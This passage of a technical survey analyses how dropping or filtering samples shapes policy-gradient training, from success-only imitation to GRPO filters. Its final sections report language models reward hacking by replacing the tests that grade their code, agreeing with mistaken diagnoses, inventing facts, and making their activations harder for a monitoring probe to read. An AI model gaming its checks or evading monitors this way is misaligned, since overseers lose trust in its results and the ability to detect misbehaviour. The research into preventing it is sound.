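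−∇ℓ = (1/ρ) E[R Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] = (1/ρ) ∇ρ

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE direction with a baseline of zero. A failed run has a reward of 0, so it adds nothing to the REINFORCE sum, and deleting it leaves the direction unchanged. The factor 1/ρ only makes the step longer. At a success rate ρ of 10 percent, the same learning rate produces a step ten times as long.

The equivalence holds for one step on fresh data. Developers usually take many steps on the same kept runs, because generating runs takes more compute than training on them. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that produced the data. Further updates pull it toward π₊, the fixed target defined by the old policy and its successes, and are no longer policy gradients for the current policy.

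*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives another account of the later steps. The new policy's success rate equals the average of R × u over the old policy's runs, where u is the ratio of a run's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Replacing u with 1 + log u, which is never larger, gives a lower bound on the success rate, and maximizing that bound amounts to imitating the successes. Because u and 1 + log u are equal only at u = 1, the bound equals the true success rate at the old policy and becomes looser as the new policy moves away from it.

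In return, discarding failures makes training stable. An update that penalizes failures on old data can lower their log-probability without limit, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns can ruin the model. Without the failures, the objective has a maximum. But *Agent Q* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on filtered data tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning at generating text, particularly in reasoning.

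The match with REINFORCE also depends on who produced the successes. If they are fixed demonstrations by an expert, the imitation update is equivalent to a policy gradient that weights each demonstrated answer by one over the model's own probability of giving it. This weight is largest for the answers the model is least likely to give, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) identifies it as a key reason why fine-tuning on demonstrations generalizes worse than reinforcement learning.

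### The same data ruins a critic

When a critic is trained only on successes, every return in its data is 1, so it predicts 1 for every state and action in that data. This includes S1, from which the coin-tosser fails three times in four. All the estimated advantages are then zero. With a discount factor below 1, the critic can learn how quickly successful runs finished, but not how often runs succeed. A critic trained alongside a policy therefore must be trained on failures too.

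In Armstrong's example, the two uses of the data lead to opposite choices. If γ is 1 and the values are read as probabilities of success, a succeeds a third of the time and b half the time. Deleting the runs that a human interrupted in the dangerous state made a value learner prefer a.

Now suppose the old policy takes each action equally often and the engineer trains a new one to imitate only the successful runs. None of these passes through the dangerous state either. But successful a-runs make up a sixth of all runs and successful b-runs a quarter, so b accounts for 60 percent of the successes and the new policy correctly shifts toward it. The value estimate for a divides by the number of a-runs left after deletion, so it doesn't reflect how many were deleted. Imitation depends on how many successful runs each action has, and a has fewer because so many of its runs failed.

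Successful runs can still give the policy a misleading picture of the situations it will face. Russo shows that they visit a state in proportion to how often the old policy visited it, multiplied by its chance of success:

d₊(s) = d(s) × V(s) / ρ

Suppose a robot succeeds in half of its runs overall but in only one in a hundred after a fall. If only successful runs are kept, falls will appear in the training data at a fiftieth of their normal rate. A policy trained to imitate those runs won't always be as lucky as they were, so it will fall more often than they did, and it will have few examples of how to recover.

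Russo bounds how much the success rate of a policy that only approximates π₊ can differ from that of π₊ itself. The difference is at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the policy's excess imitation loss per run and M is the largest factor by which π₊ visits any state more often than the successful runs did. In a deterministic world, M is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 guarantees a success rate within 10 percentage points of that of π₊. For the robot, M could be much larger, which would weaken the guarantee.

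Because the corridor is deterministic, a policy that imitates the successful runs exactly will reproduce them in the same proportions. It will therefore earn 0.68 from S1, matching the inflated estimate.

### High scores and luck

Many tasks have graded returns, so a developer must decide what counts as success. Conditioning on a high score can go wrong even with unlimited data if part of the score is luck.

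Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a simple gambling task in which the learner takes one of three actions. The safe action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average. One of them pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5, so its other outcomes must average −6. The old policy picks each action a third of the time. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A policy that imitates them earns

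(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

This is better than the old policy, which averages below −0.5, but taking the safe action every time would earn 1. The runs in which the gamble lost are missing, so the gamble always wins in the kept data. More data would only reproduce the same proportions more precisely.

The choice of threshold can also make a policy worse than the one it started from. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, compare an action that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and an action that can reliably earn 10. Suppose the gamble otherwise pays nothing, the safe action always pays 10, and the old policy picks each half the time. The result then depends on the keep rule:

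| Keep rule | Share of kept runs that gambled | Average return after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every run | 50% | 5.5 |
| Keep a run with probability return/100 | 9% | 9.2 |
| Keep runs that earned at least 10 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Keep runs that earned 100 | 100% | 1.0 |

Russo calls the second rule a faithful reduction. It rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each run with probability equal to its rescaled return, so all the earlier guarantees apply to the average return. The rules with a fixed threshold replace the return with a proxy reward, whether the run passed the threshold, so the guarantees apply only to the probability of passing it.

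A further result separates what a proxy gains from what it risks. Write Ĩ, Ã and π̃₊ for the action-influence, advantage and new policy under the proxy. At any state,

A(s, π̃₊) / A(s, π₊) = √(Ĩ(s) / I(s)) × Corr(A, Ã)

The left side is the gain in true return from imitating runs that pass the proxy, relative to the gain from the faithful rule. The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy distinguishes between actions than the faithful rule does. The correlation, which Russo calls alignment, indicates whether the proxy favours the right ones. In the table, a bar of 10 has a correlation of 1 and multiplies the gain by 1.2. A bar of 100 distinguishes between the actions slightly more sharply, but its correlation is −1, so the gain becomes a loss. The same formula applies when the score is flawed for reasons other than luck, such as a grader that rewards cheating.

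Russo also gives an example with 100 arms that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, but their payoffs follow U-shaped Beta distributions, so most results are close to 0 or 1. The remaining arm follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution and nearly always pays around 0.9. The old policy picks arms uniformly at random, so its average payoff is 0.504.

The faithful rule raises the average only to about 0.507, since even a mediocre arm passes half the time. If the developer keeps only runs that scored above 0.8, the special arm passes 92 percent of the time and a typical mediocre arm 30 percent, so the average rises to about 0.512. But at a threshold of 0.99, the special arm passes 1.5 percent of the time and a typical mediocre arm 6 percent, because the volatile arms produce more near-perfect scores. Imitating those runs lowers the average to about 0.501, below what it was before training.

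### When requesting a high return works

Decision Transformers don't delete low-scoring runs, but they have the same problem with luck. Given a target return g, the ideal policy of this kind takes each action with probability

π(a | s, g) = π₀(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

which is the Bayes formula again, with "earned exactly g" in place of "succeeded". (*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version for continuous returns, with densities in place of probabilities.)

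Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that such a policy comes close to its target under three conditions:

- At least a fraction α of the runs in the data earned the target return from the starting state.
- The world is nearly deterministic. Each action in each state has one standard outcome, and the chance of any other is at most ε.
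- The learner keeps its target consistent during a run by subtracting each reward as it arrives.

With H steps per run and rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². For ten steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unusual outcome (ε = 0.001), and a tenth of runs on target (α = 0.1), this limit is 1.2 out of a possible 10. If the world is deterministic, the shortfall is zero, and requesting the best achievable return produces an optimal policy, provided the data contain that return.

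None of this applies when luck determines the return. In one counterexample, the first action always gives a return of 1 − ε, and the second gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A learner conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action, because the first never gives exactly 1.

In another example, changing the target doesn't help. A good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but the old policy pulls it only 10 percent of the time. A bad arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and gets the other 90 percent of pulls. Each arm produces half of the successes, so the new policy pulls each half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues correctly count this as a failure, because the average reward is 0.5 when it could be 0.9. It is also a large improvement by Russo's standard, since the old policy averaged 0.18. A learner that can collect fresh runs will pull the good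 arm 90 percent of the time after a second round and about 99 percent after a third, but a learner with a fixed dataset gets only the first round.

Even in a deterministic task, the learner needs examples of the target return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct such a task, in which each reward is worth 1 on one route and only 0.5 on the other, but the old policy rarely takes the actions that produce rewards on the better route. Modest returns are therefore more common on the worse route, and a learner asked for one takes that route. Only a return too high for the worse route identifies the better one, and finding an example takes on the order of 10^(H/2) runs for a task of H steps, or ten billion runs for 20 steps.

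Q-learning avoids this by learning from single transitions, which it can combine across runs. If one run shows how to reach a junction and another shows how to get from there to the reward, Q-learning can join the two, which a policy conditioned on the return of whole runs generally can't do. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recover some of this ability in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* by resetting the target at every step to the best return from the current state found in the data.

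These weaknesses also show up in experiments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods that learn from transitions did better than return conditioning on most of the standard control datasets they tried. The gap was widest in mazes, where the learner has to join parts of different runs. Return conditioning still did well on a hand-manipulation dataset of only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not optimal. One of the two transition-based methods was very unstable on that dataset.

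### Separating skill from luck

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that a run met the target gives no extra information about how the world responded to the learner's actions. "Took the gamble" meets this condition, but "earned 1 in the gambling task" does not, because it shows that the gamble succeeded.

Their repair, ESPER, sorts runs into clusters that satisfy the condition. One network assigns each run to a cluster, and a second is trained to predict from the cluster what the world will do next. Training penalizes the first network if the cluster helps with that prediction, and rewards it if the cluster helps predict the learner's own actions. ESPER then labels every run with the average return of its cluster, so winning and losing runs of the same gamble get the same label, and trains a policy to imitate the actions given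 that label.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates action values from fixed datasets. In their Connect Four task, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20 percent chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. Half of the data comes from a player that puts every piece in that column, which wins only if the opponent doesn't block it. In their version of the sliding-tile game 2048, new tiles appear at random, and the learner earns 1 if it builds a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best average return. The maximum on every task is 1.

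| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the game 2048, training on all five million frames instead of 5 percent of them didn't improve the return-conditioned policy, while ESPER came closer to its targets.

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't account for randomness in the rewards, and that it merges different behaviours that have the same average return. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, gives the policy a learned code that summarizes the rest of the run. The code must carry no information about the next reward or next state beyond what the history and current action already reveal. To act, the learner samples many codes, predicts the average return for each, and follows the one with the highest prediction. If this constraint holds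 exactly and training is perfect, the prediction equals the return the policy will actually earn.

The paper tested Dichotomy of Control on the two-arm problem where the good arm is rarely pulled, using 1,000 samples. Return conditioning and imitation of the successes both favored neither arm, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. However, the method still can't combine good parts of different runs.

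Both repairs use the average return of a cluster or a code, which includes the losing bets. That average is a kind of value estimate, and the policy imitates actions according to it instead of the result of one run. Kumar and colleagues had taken a step in this direction in 2019. Their more effective variant used the estimated advantage of each action as the target, with a separately trained value function as the baseline.

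### Text, tools and users

When a language model answers a question without outside help, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Adding a token to the text has only one possible result, so all the randomness before grading comes from the model's own choices, which training can reproduce. M is therefore 1, and a model that exactly imitates its successful answers will encounter the same partial answers it saw in training. This removes the problem of lucky transitions and may partly explain why fine-tuning on correct solutions works as well as it does.

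Guessing remains a problem because filtering on the final answer keeps about half of the guesses on yes-or-no questions, along with whatever reasoning preceded them. A correct guess counts in the theory as a good action, since the same answer to the same question will always be right. But a network trained on many questions can't always tell in advance which ones a guess will get right, and to that extent the choice of question acts like chance.

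If the grader makes random errors, luck again affects which answers are kept. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time, and the grader passes 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. About 31 percent of the kept answers will be wrong. Imitating them still raises the model's accuracy to 69 percent, and a second round raises it to 95 percent. Such errors slow learning but don't reverse it, as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Keeping only the very highest scores is riskier, because it favours answers on which the grader's scores vary most, as with the volatile arms above.

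Tools also make the transitions random. A coding agent doesn't control whether a server responds or a flaky test passes. If runs usually fail after a time-out, the successful transcripts will contain few time-outs, and an agent trained on them will have little practice handling time-outs.

Users are another source of chance, and Paster and colleagues give conversation as an example of a random environment. Suppose one style of reply gets five stars from 30 percent of users and one star from the rest, while another gets four stars from everyone. The first averages 2.2 stars and the second 4. A developer who fine-tunes only on five-star conversations will train the model to use the first style every time.

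## Dropping samples from a policy-gradient update

A policy gradient compares each sample's reward with a baseline, so dropping a sample removes its contribution to the update and may also remove it from the baseline used for the other samples. Neither effect arises in the first step of success conditioning, where failures have zero reward and the baseline is zero. When the baseline is the mean reward of a group, as in GRPO, a failure has a negative advantage, so discarding it removes a contribution that would have made that failure less likely.

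Developers drop answers that ran too long, came from an old policy or set off a monitor for cheating. The algebra shows that dropping an answer flagged for cheating does not punish it, even mildly.

### What the update follows

Suppose a model writes several answers to one prompt, and a fixed keep rule judges each answer on its own. Let κ be the probability that an answer passes the filter, and let J be the average reward of the answers that pass, E[R | kept]. Among the answers that pass, each appears with probability π(y | kept) = π(y) / κ. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

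∇ log π(y) = ∇ log π(y | kept) + ∇ log κ

If m answers pass and the baseline is their mean reward R̄, the update is

(1/m) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

with the sum running over the kept answers. The term ∇ log κ is the same for all of them, and the differences Rᵢ − R̄ sum to zero, so it cancels. The rest is an ordinary policy gradient for the filtered policy, and on average it equals

((m − 1)/m) ∇E[R | kept]

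The factor in front appears because each answer counts toward its own baseline. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting a group's mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the other answers, apart from this constant.

The update is therefore a correct gradient, but for a different objective. It raises the average reward of the answers that pass the filter, but not necessarily that of all answers. It meets only the weaker of the two guarantees that Gholipour and colleagues distinguish.

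Because ∇ log κ cancels, the update also doesn't push the policy toward or away from passing the filter. Dropping an answer treats it as average, however bad it was, since putting it back with a reward of exactly R̄ would leave the baseline unchanged and give the answer an advantage of zero.

We can also write down what the filter removes. If the dropped answers have rewards of their own, the gradient for all answers is

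∇E[R] = κ ∇J + (1 − κ) E[(R − J) ∇ log π | dropped]

and the filter deletes the second term. If it drops answers at random, that term points the same way as the first, so losing it only shortens the step. If it drops a particular kind of answer, the policy loses whatever it would have learned about that kind.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy solves a problem 30 percent of the time, for a reward of 1, and fails 50 percent of the time, for a reward of 0. The other 20 percent of the time, it does something else, such as rewriting the tests, and the developers drop those samples. The mean reward of the kept samples is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so solving has an advantage of +0.625 and failing has an advantage of −0.375.

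Suppose the policy is a softmax, which stores a number (a logit) for each behaviour and picks each behaviour with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With a learning rate of 1, the average update changes each logit by the behaviour's share of the kept answers times its advantage. The logit for solving changes by 0.375 × 0.625 = +0.234, the logit for failing by 0.625 × (−0.375) = −0.234, and the logit for the dropped behaviour by 0.

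For a small step, a behaviour's probability changes by its current probability times the amount by which its logit change exceeds the policy's average logit change. The average here is 0.3 × 0.234 − 0.5 × 0.234 = −0.047. The dropped behaviour's logit did not change while the average fell, so its probability rises by 0.2 × 0.047 = 0.0094 per unit of learning rate.

If the developers keep those answers and score them 0, the baseline is 0.3 and the advantages are +0.7, −0.3 and −0.3. The logits change by +0.21, −0.15 and −0.06, with a probability-weighted average of −0.024. The third behaviour's probability now changes by 0.2 × (−0.06 + 0.024) = −0.0072, so it becomes rarer.

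With s for the probability of solving, f for failing and d for the dropped behaviour, the change under dropping is

d s f (f − s) / (s + f)²

Whether the dropped behaviour becomes more or less common depends only on the balance of failures and successes. It becomes more common while failures outnumber successes, and rarer once successes are in the majority.

Because the other two logits always move by equal and opposite amounts, we can calculate how common the dropped behaviour is throughout training. In the example, it peaks at 20.5 percent, when solving and failing are equally common, and then declines toward zero. On a harder problem, where the policy starts by solving 1 percent of the time, failing 79 percent and showing the dropped behaviour 20 percent, that behaviour reaches 53 percent before it declines. If we score the behaviour 0 instead of dropping it, it still climbs to about 30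 percent, because the update pushes hardest against whatever the policy does most, which at first is ordinary failure.

The dropped behaviour drifts only because of how a softmax parameterises probabilities. The objective doesn't cause the drift, because the average reward of kept answers is s/(s + f), which doesn't depend on d. A natural policy gradient corrects for the parameterisation and would leave the dropped behaviour at 20 percent. A neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so its probabilities can drift in many more ways. If a kept answer resembles the dropped ones and earns a high reward, reinforcing it can make the dropped behaviour more common too.

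### Dropping after the baseline

The order of operations matters. A program may compute the baseline from all the answers and only then mask some of them. If b is the mean reward of all the answers, the average update over the survivors is roughly

∇J + (J − b) ∇ log κ

and the push toward or away from the filter no longer cancels. If the masked answers scored low, b is below J, and the extra term favours answers that pass. If they scored high, as successful cheating does, b is above J, and the extra term favours answers that don't.

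The table compares the options in the worked example. The last column gives the change in the third behaviour's probability per unit of learning rate.

| Treatment of the third behaviour | Advantage of solving | Advantage of failing | Advantage of the third behaviour | Change in its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop before computing the baseline | +0.625 | −0.375 | none | +0.0094 |
| Record a reward of 0, mask afterwards | +0.7 | −0.3 | none | +0.0057 |
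| Record a reward of 1, mask afterwards | +0.5 | −0.5 | none | +0.0155 |
| Keep with a reward of 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.0320 |
| Keep with a reward of 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.0072 |
| Keep with a reward of −1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −0.0464 |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make. If a developer masks cheating answers after their full marks have raised the baseline, the policy drifts about half as much as it would if the developer rewarded the cheating outright.

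*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, describes a filter applied after standardized advantages are computed for a group of answers. It keeps only the answers whose advantage exceeds a threshold in absolute value. In a group of eight with seven right answers, each right answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. A threshold of 0.5 would remove all seven right answers, so the update would use only the wrong answer and push its probability down.

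### Filters that depend only on the scores

One very common filter avoids these problems almost entirely, because it removes only unanimous groups, the ones from which GRPO learns nothing anyway. Bay and Yearick give the exact size of the update for every other group. If k of G answers are right, it is

σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where s̄₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the right answers and s̄₋ is the average over the wrong ones. The standard deviation σ is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split.

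*DAPO* (2025), a training system for language models, discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups, a method called dynamic sampling. It does this because, as a model improves, it answers more prompts correctly on every try, so fewer prompts contribute to each batch and the gradient gets noisier. With this filter, training reached the same performance in less time.

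The waste can be large. A group of G samples is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44 percent would be unanimous, and with groups of 64, 17 percent. About 11 percent of the problems had a measured success rate of exactly 0 or 1, so by this formula their groups would be unanimous at any size.

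Discarding a group that contributed nothing can't bias what the model learns about that prompt, but it can change the relative weight of different prompts, depending on how the program replaces the group. If the program draws new prompts from the same pool, every prompt's average contribution grows by the same factor. With 44 percent of groups unanimous, the step becomes about 1.8 times longer and keeps its average direction. If the program instead retries the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the prompt's weight is divided by its chance of producing one. With groups of eight, that triples the weight of a prompt the model solves 5 percent of the time and barely affects one it solves half the time.

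Bay and Yearick simulated retrying on 6,000 prompts, each represented only by an adjustable success rate. Ordinary GRPO raised the hardest quarter of prompts to an average success rate of 0.99 in 150 steps. Retrying got there sooner but needed 3.5 times as many samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the cost for a program that draws answers one at a time until it has at least one success and one failure:

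E[number of answers] = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This comes to 3 answers at a success rate of one half, 20 at 5 percent and 100 at 1 percent. The paper also warns that published step counts for dynamic sampling usually include only the learning steps, and that there may be five times as many sampling steps.

Two papers argue that the filter distorts learning on hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter biases training toward a narrow band of medium difficulty by discarding most groups from very hard and very easy prompts. The concern about hard prompts is reasonable, but the filter isn't the main cause, because an all-wrong group has no gradient in GRPO even if it is kept. The main cause is that eight attempts at a hard prompt often all fail, which the proposed remedy addresses by spending more samples on hard prompts.

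*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that when the success rate is below one half, dynamic sampling multiplies the average size of the advantage by more for wrong answers than for right ones. For groups of eight and a success rate of 5 percent, the factors are about 3.3 and 1.0. The paper concludes that the model learns more to avoid the wrong answers it has seen than to strengthen the rare right ones. But the factor is larger for wrong answers because the filter removes many that had an advantage of zero, which raises the average over those that remain. In every group with both right and wrong answers, the total push toward right answers still equals the total push away from wrong ones, as it did without the filter.

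More generally, when answers are scored only as right or wrong, a filter that depends only on the scores can change the size of a prompt's average update but not its direction, as long as it doesn't favour wrong answers over right ones. On average, ∇ log π is ∇p/p for right answers and −∇p/(1 − p) for wrong ones, where p is the probability of a right answer. The filter can only change how much weight these two averages get, and both are multiples of ∇p. Success conditioning is the extreme case, since it gives all the weight to right answers. A filter that depends on anything else about an answer, such as its length or whether it looks like cheating, can also change the update's direction.

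### What removing failed groups did for REINFORCE

Outside GRPO, an all-wrong group can have a large effect. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems with four answers per problem. Their plain version of REINFORCE gave right answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. When all four answers were wrong, the update therefore worked to make each of them less likely. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics tests.

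| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Right answers only (RAFT++) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE without unanimous groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

REINFORCE matched GRPO once it dropped the groups whose responses were all right or all wrong. In more detailed tests on the LLaMA model, removing only the all-wrong groups produced most of the improvement in training reward. Removing only the all-right groups had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over plain REINFORCE comes from its implicit filtering of all-wrong groups.

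Dropping all-wrong groups can't help by correcting a bias, because their gradients point in the right direction on average. With n answers per problem and a success rate of p, these groups supply a fraction (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / 2 of the problem's average gradient under this reward. For four answers and a success rate of 5 percent, 81 percent of groups are all wrong and supply 43 percent of the gradient, so removing them takes away almost half the weight of a hard problem. The gain comes from less noise, since pushing down four wrong answers gives little indication of which other answer to raise. Xiong and colleagues likewise suggest that high variance and misleading gradients are the likely reason these groups hurt training.

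One of their comparisons fits this explanation less well. Subtracting each group's mean reward also sets the advantages in an all-wrong group to zero, but when they made only this change, the training reward didn't improve and the model moved further from its starting point. The length of the steps, or the balance between right and wrong answers in mixed groups, may matter as well.

In the experiment, learning from wrong answers also helped sustain improvement. The model trained only on right answers improved faster at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied, and its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. GRPO, which still learned from wrong answers in mixed groups, then overtook it.

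### Dropping the samples that do harm

Other filters are designed to identify individual samples that make the policy worse. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sample's influence as how the final policy would differ if training had skipped that sample. Skipping a sample changes the policy's parameters, which in turn changes the data that later policies collect. Retraining for each sample would take far too much compute, so the method estimates how a small change in the parameters would carry through later updates.

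The filtering method trains PPO as usual for up to five rounds and scores every sample. It then returns to the starting policy and trains again without the worst samples. On six standard control tasks, it needed 42.8 percent less new experience on average to match ordinary PPO. Scoring and retraining add 62 to 128 percent to the computing time of each round, so total time fell by a smaller percentage, and on two tasks the method took longer than ordinary PPO.

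Performance depends on how many samples are discarded. On the Ant task, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, every discard ratio from 5 to 100 percent did better than no filtering. (The ratio appears to apply only to samples with harmful scores, so 100 percent doesn't mean discarding everything.) On HalfCheetah, another walking task, ratios of 50 and 100 percent ended below ordinary PPO. Ratios of 10 to 20 percent worked best.

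The limit probably arises because the scores are rough. When Liu and colleagues removed random subsets of the data and retrained, the measured effects correlated at only about 0.2 with the predicted ones on these two tasks. Such scores may identify a few clearly harmful samples, but a filter that acts on all of them will throw away many useful ones. Scoring a sample only by its effect on the current round is even less reliable. In a lunar landing task, some samples that looked harmful at first helped several rounds later.

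In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule. They compute a gradient for each trajectory or answer and drop those that point against the batch average. PPO learned faster with this filter in two small grid worlds, and the improvement was larger in the harder one, where the learner has to find a key and unlock a door.

They also tried it with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, using a model with one billion parameters. The next table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy over five runs, in percentage points.

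| Filter | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.2 | – |
| GRPO, no filter | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Drop answers whose gradient opposes the average | 54.8 | 0.8 |
| Drop 5 percent at random | 52.1 | 3.4 |
| Drop 10 percent at random | 45.1 | 11.8 |
| Drop the 5 percent with the lowest advantages | 45.2 | 21.0 |
| Drop the 10 percent with the lowest advantages | 49.7 | 11.3 |

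Even discarding one answer in twenty could leave the average below the untrained model's. Random dropping shouldn't change the direction of the average update. The very large standard deviations suggest that a few runs collapsed while the others did well. Computing the advantages and then dropping the samples with the lowest ones is different, because it systematically removes the updates that push the model away from the worst answers.

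The gradient filter assumes, as Jia and colleagues state, that most samples in a batch point in a useful direction. That assumption is less safe when useful samples are rare. If most answers in a batch exploit the same flaw in the reward, an honest answer may be the one whose gradient opposes the average. Results on harder mathematics were mixed. In single training runs on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, ordinary GRPO stayed at the untrained model's 10.6 percent. One version of the filter scored 9.2 percent, and another, which leaves each answer out of the average it is compared with, scored 13.3 percent.

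The evidence for both filters is experimental. Neither comes with a proof that updates on the remaining samples optimize the original objective or a known replacement.

### Screening or penalizing reward hacking

The difference between dropping a sample and penalizing it matters most in reward hacking. A developer with a monitor that flags hacking can drop the flagged answers from the update or keep them in with a penalty.

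In *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), Wong and others compared the two. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with GRPO. A loophole in the environment let the model replace the function that tested its code. Before training, it tried this in about 0.1 percent of answers. After 200 steps with no countermeasure, it hacked successfully in 79 percent of evaluation answers. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests.

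The first experiments used a perfect monitor, which always identified correctly whether an answer was a hack. Hacking stayed at about 0 percent with a penalty, but with screening it reached 0.9 percent and was slowly rising during training, even though no hacked answer contributed to an update. Both methods produced models that were better at programming than models trained in an environment without the loophole.

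The worked example predicts this kind of contrast. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution, so a flagged hack scored about the same as a failed attempt, as in the fifth row of the earlier table. Screening removed hacks before the program computed the baseline, as in the first row. The problems were also hard for the model, so failures outnumbered successes early on, and a dropped behaviour tends to spread when they do.

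Wong and others give a more specific explanation. Answers that solved the problem and also tried to replace the tests weren't hacks by their definition, so they stayed in the data and earned full reward. The model learned to replace the tests more often, and some of the answers in which it did so were wrong, which made them hacks. Screening can't discourage a habit that still earns reward in the answers it keeps, and the same may be true when a developer cleans transcripts. A penalty gives the model at least some examples in which the habit lowers its reward.

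Errors in the monitor make the difference larger. Suppose the model makes an honest attempt in 80 percent of its answers and succeeds in 37.5 percent of those. It hacks in the other 20 percent. The monitor misses one hack in ten, and each missed hack earns a reward of 1.

- If flagged hacks score 0, the average reward is 0.32. An honest attempt earns 0.375 on average, for an advantage of about +0.06. A hack earns 0.1 on average, for an advantage of −0.22.
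- If the developer screens flagged hacks, the average reward of the remaining answers is 0.39. An honest attempt has an average advantage of about −0.02. Nine hacks in ten have no effect, and the tenth has an advantage of +0.61, so a hack has an average advantage of about +0.06.

Under screening, the model therefore does better by hacking than by attempting a real solution, because each missed hack counts as a success and the caught hacks do nothing to offset it. But when the monitor wrongly flags a correct solution, a penalty teaches the model to avoid that solution, while screening only discards it. In the experiment, with monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, penalties reduced hacking more than screening did but also harmed programming performance more.

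These results favour penalties when the monitor is good, but they come from three training runs per setup. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) used ten runs per setup and trained for 400 steps on the programming problems. It tested two realistic kinds of monitor, an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and an LLM judge (another language model that reads the answer). With either monitor, most runs that used a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking.

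When the monitor was a probe, screening had one important advantage over penalties. Training with penalties changed the model's internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's scores, which made the probe less reliable. Wong and colleagues found no such change under screening. The derivation suggests a reason. A penalty rewards the model for passing the monitor, which the model can do by behaving better or by becoming harder to read. If an update drops flagged answers before computing the baseline, the term for passing the monitor cancels, so the update doesn't directly push the model toward either.

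Some of the screened runs still learned to hack, using hacks that the probe had been unable to recognize from the start. This fits the example with the imperfect monitor, in which every missed hack is reinforced. Screening with LLM judges showed no benefit.

Stronger intervention suppressed hacking better but was riskier. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the model from learning the hack. But when the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, the model deteriorated in 40 percent of runs until it gave only wrong answers.

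The two studies' probe results seem to conflict because the probes were trained on different examples. In the December study, a probe-based penalty kept hacking at 0 percent in all three runs, while one of the three screened runs learned to hack. That probe had been trained on examples of the loophole it was meant to detect. The later study's standard probe had seen only hacks from other settings, which is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know which hacks the model will find. When the later study trained a probe on the loophole itself, penalties again suppressed hacking, although the probe's scores still drifted in new runs.

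Wong and colleagues also tried their recommendations on two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. A probe with a simple penalty had no effect on how often it did so. Screening, a more sensitive threshold and easier training questions together cut the rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. Each of the three changes contributed to the reduction. In a biography-writing task, where the model could raise its score by inventing facts, the same combination with a probe reduced hacking by only 9 points, and screening gave a slightly worse result than a penalty.

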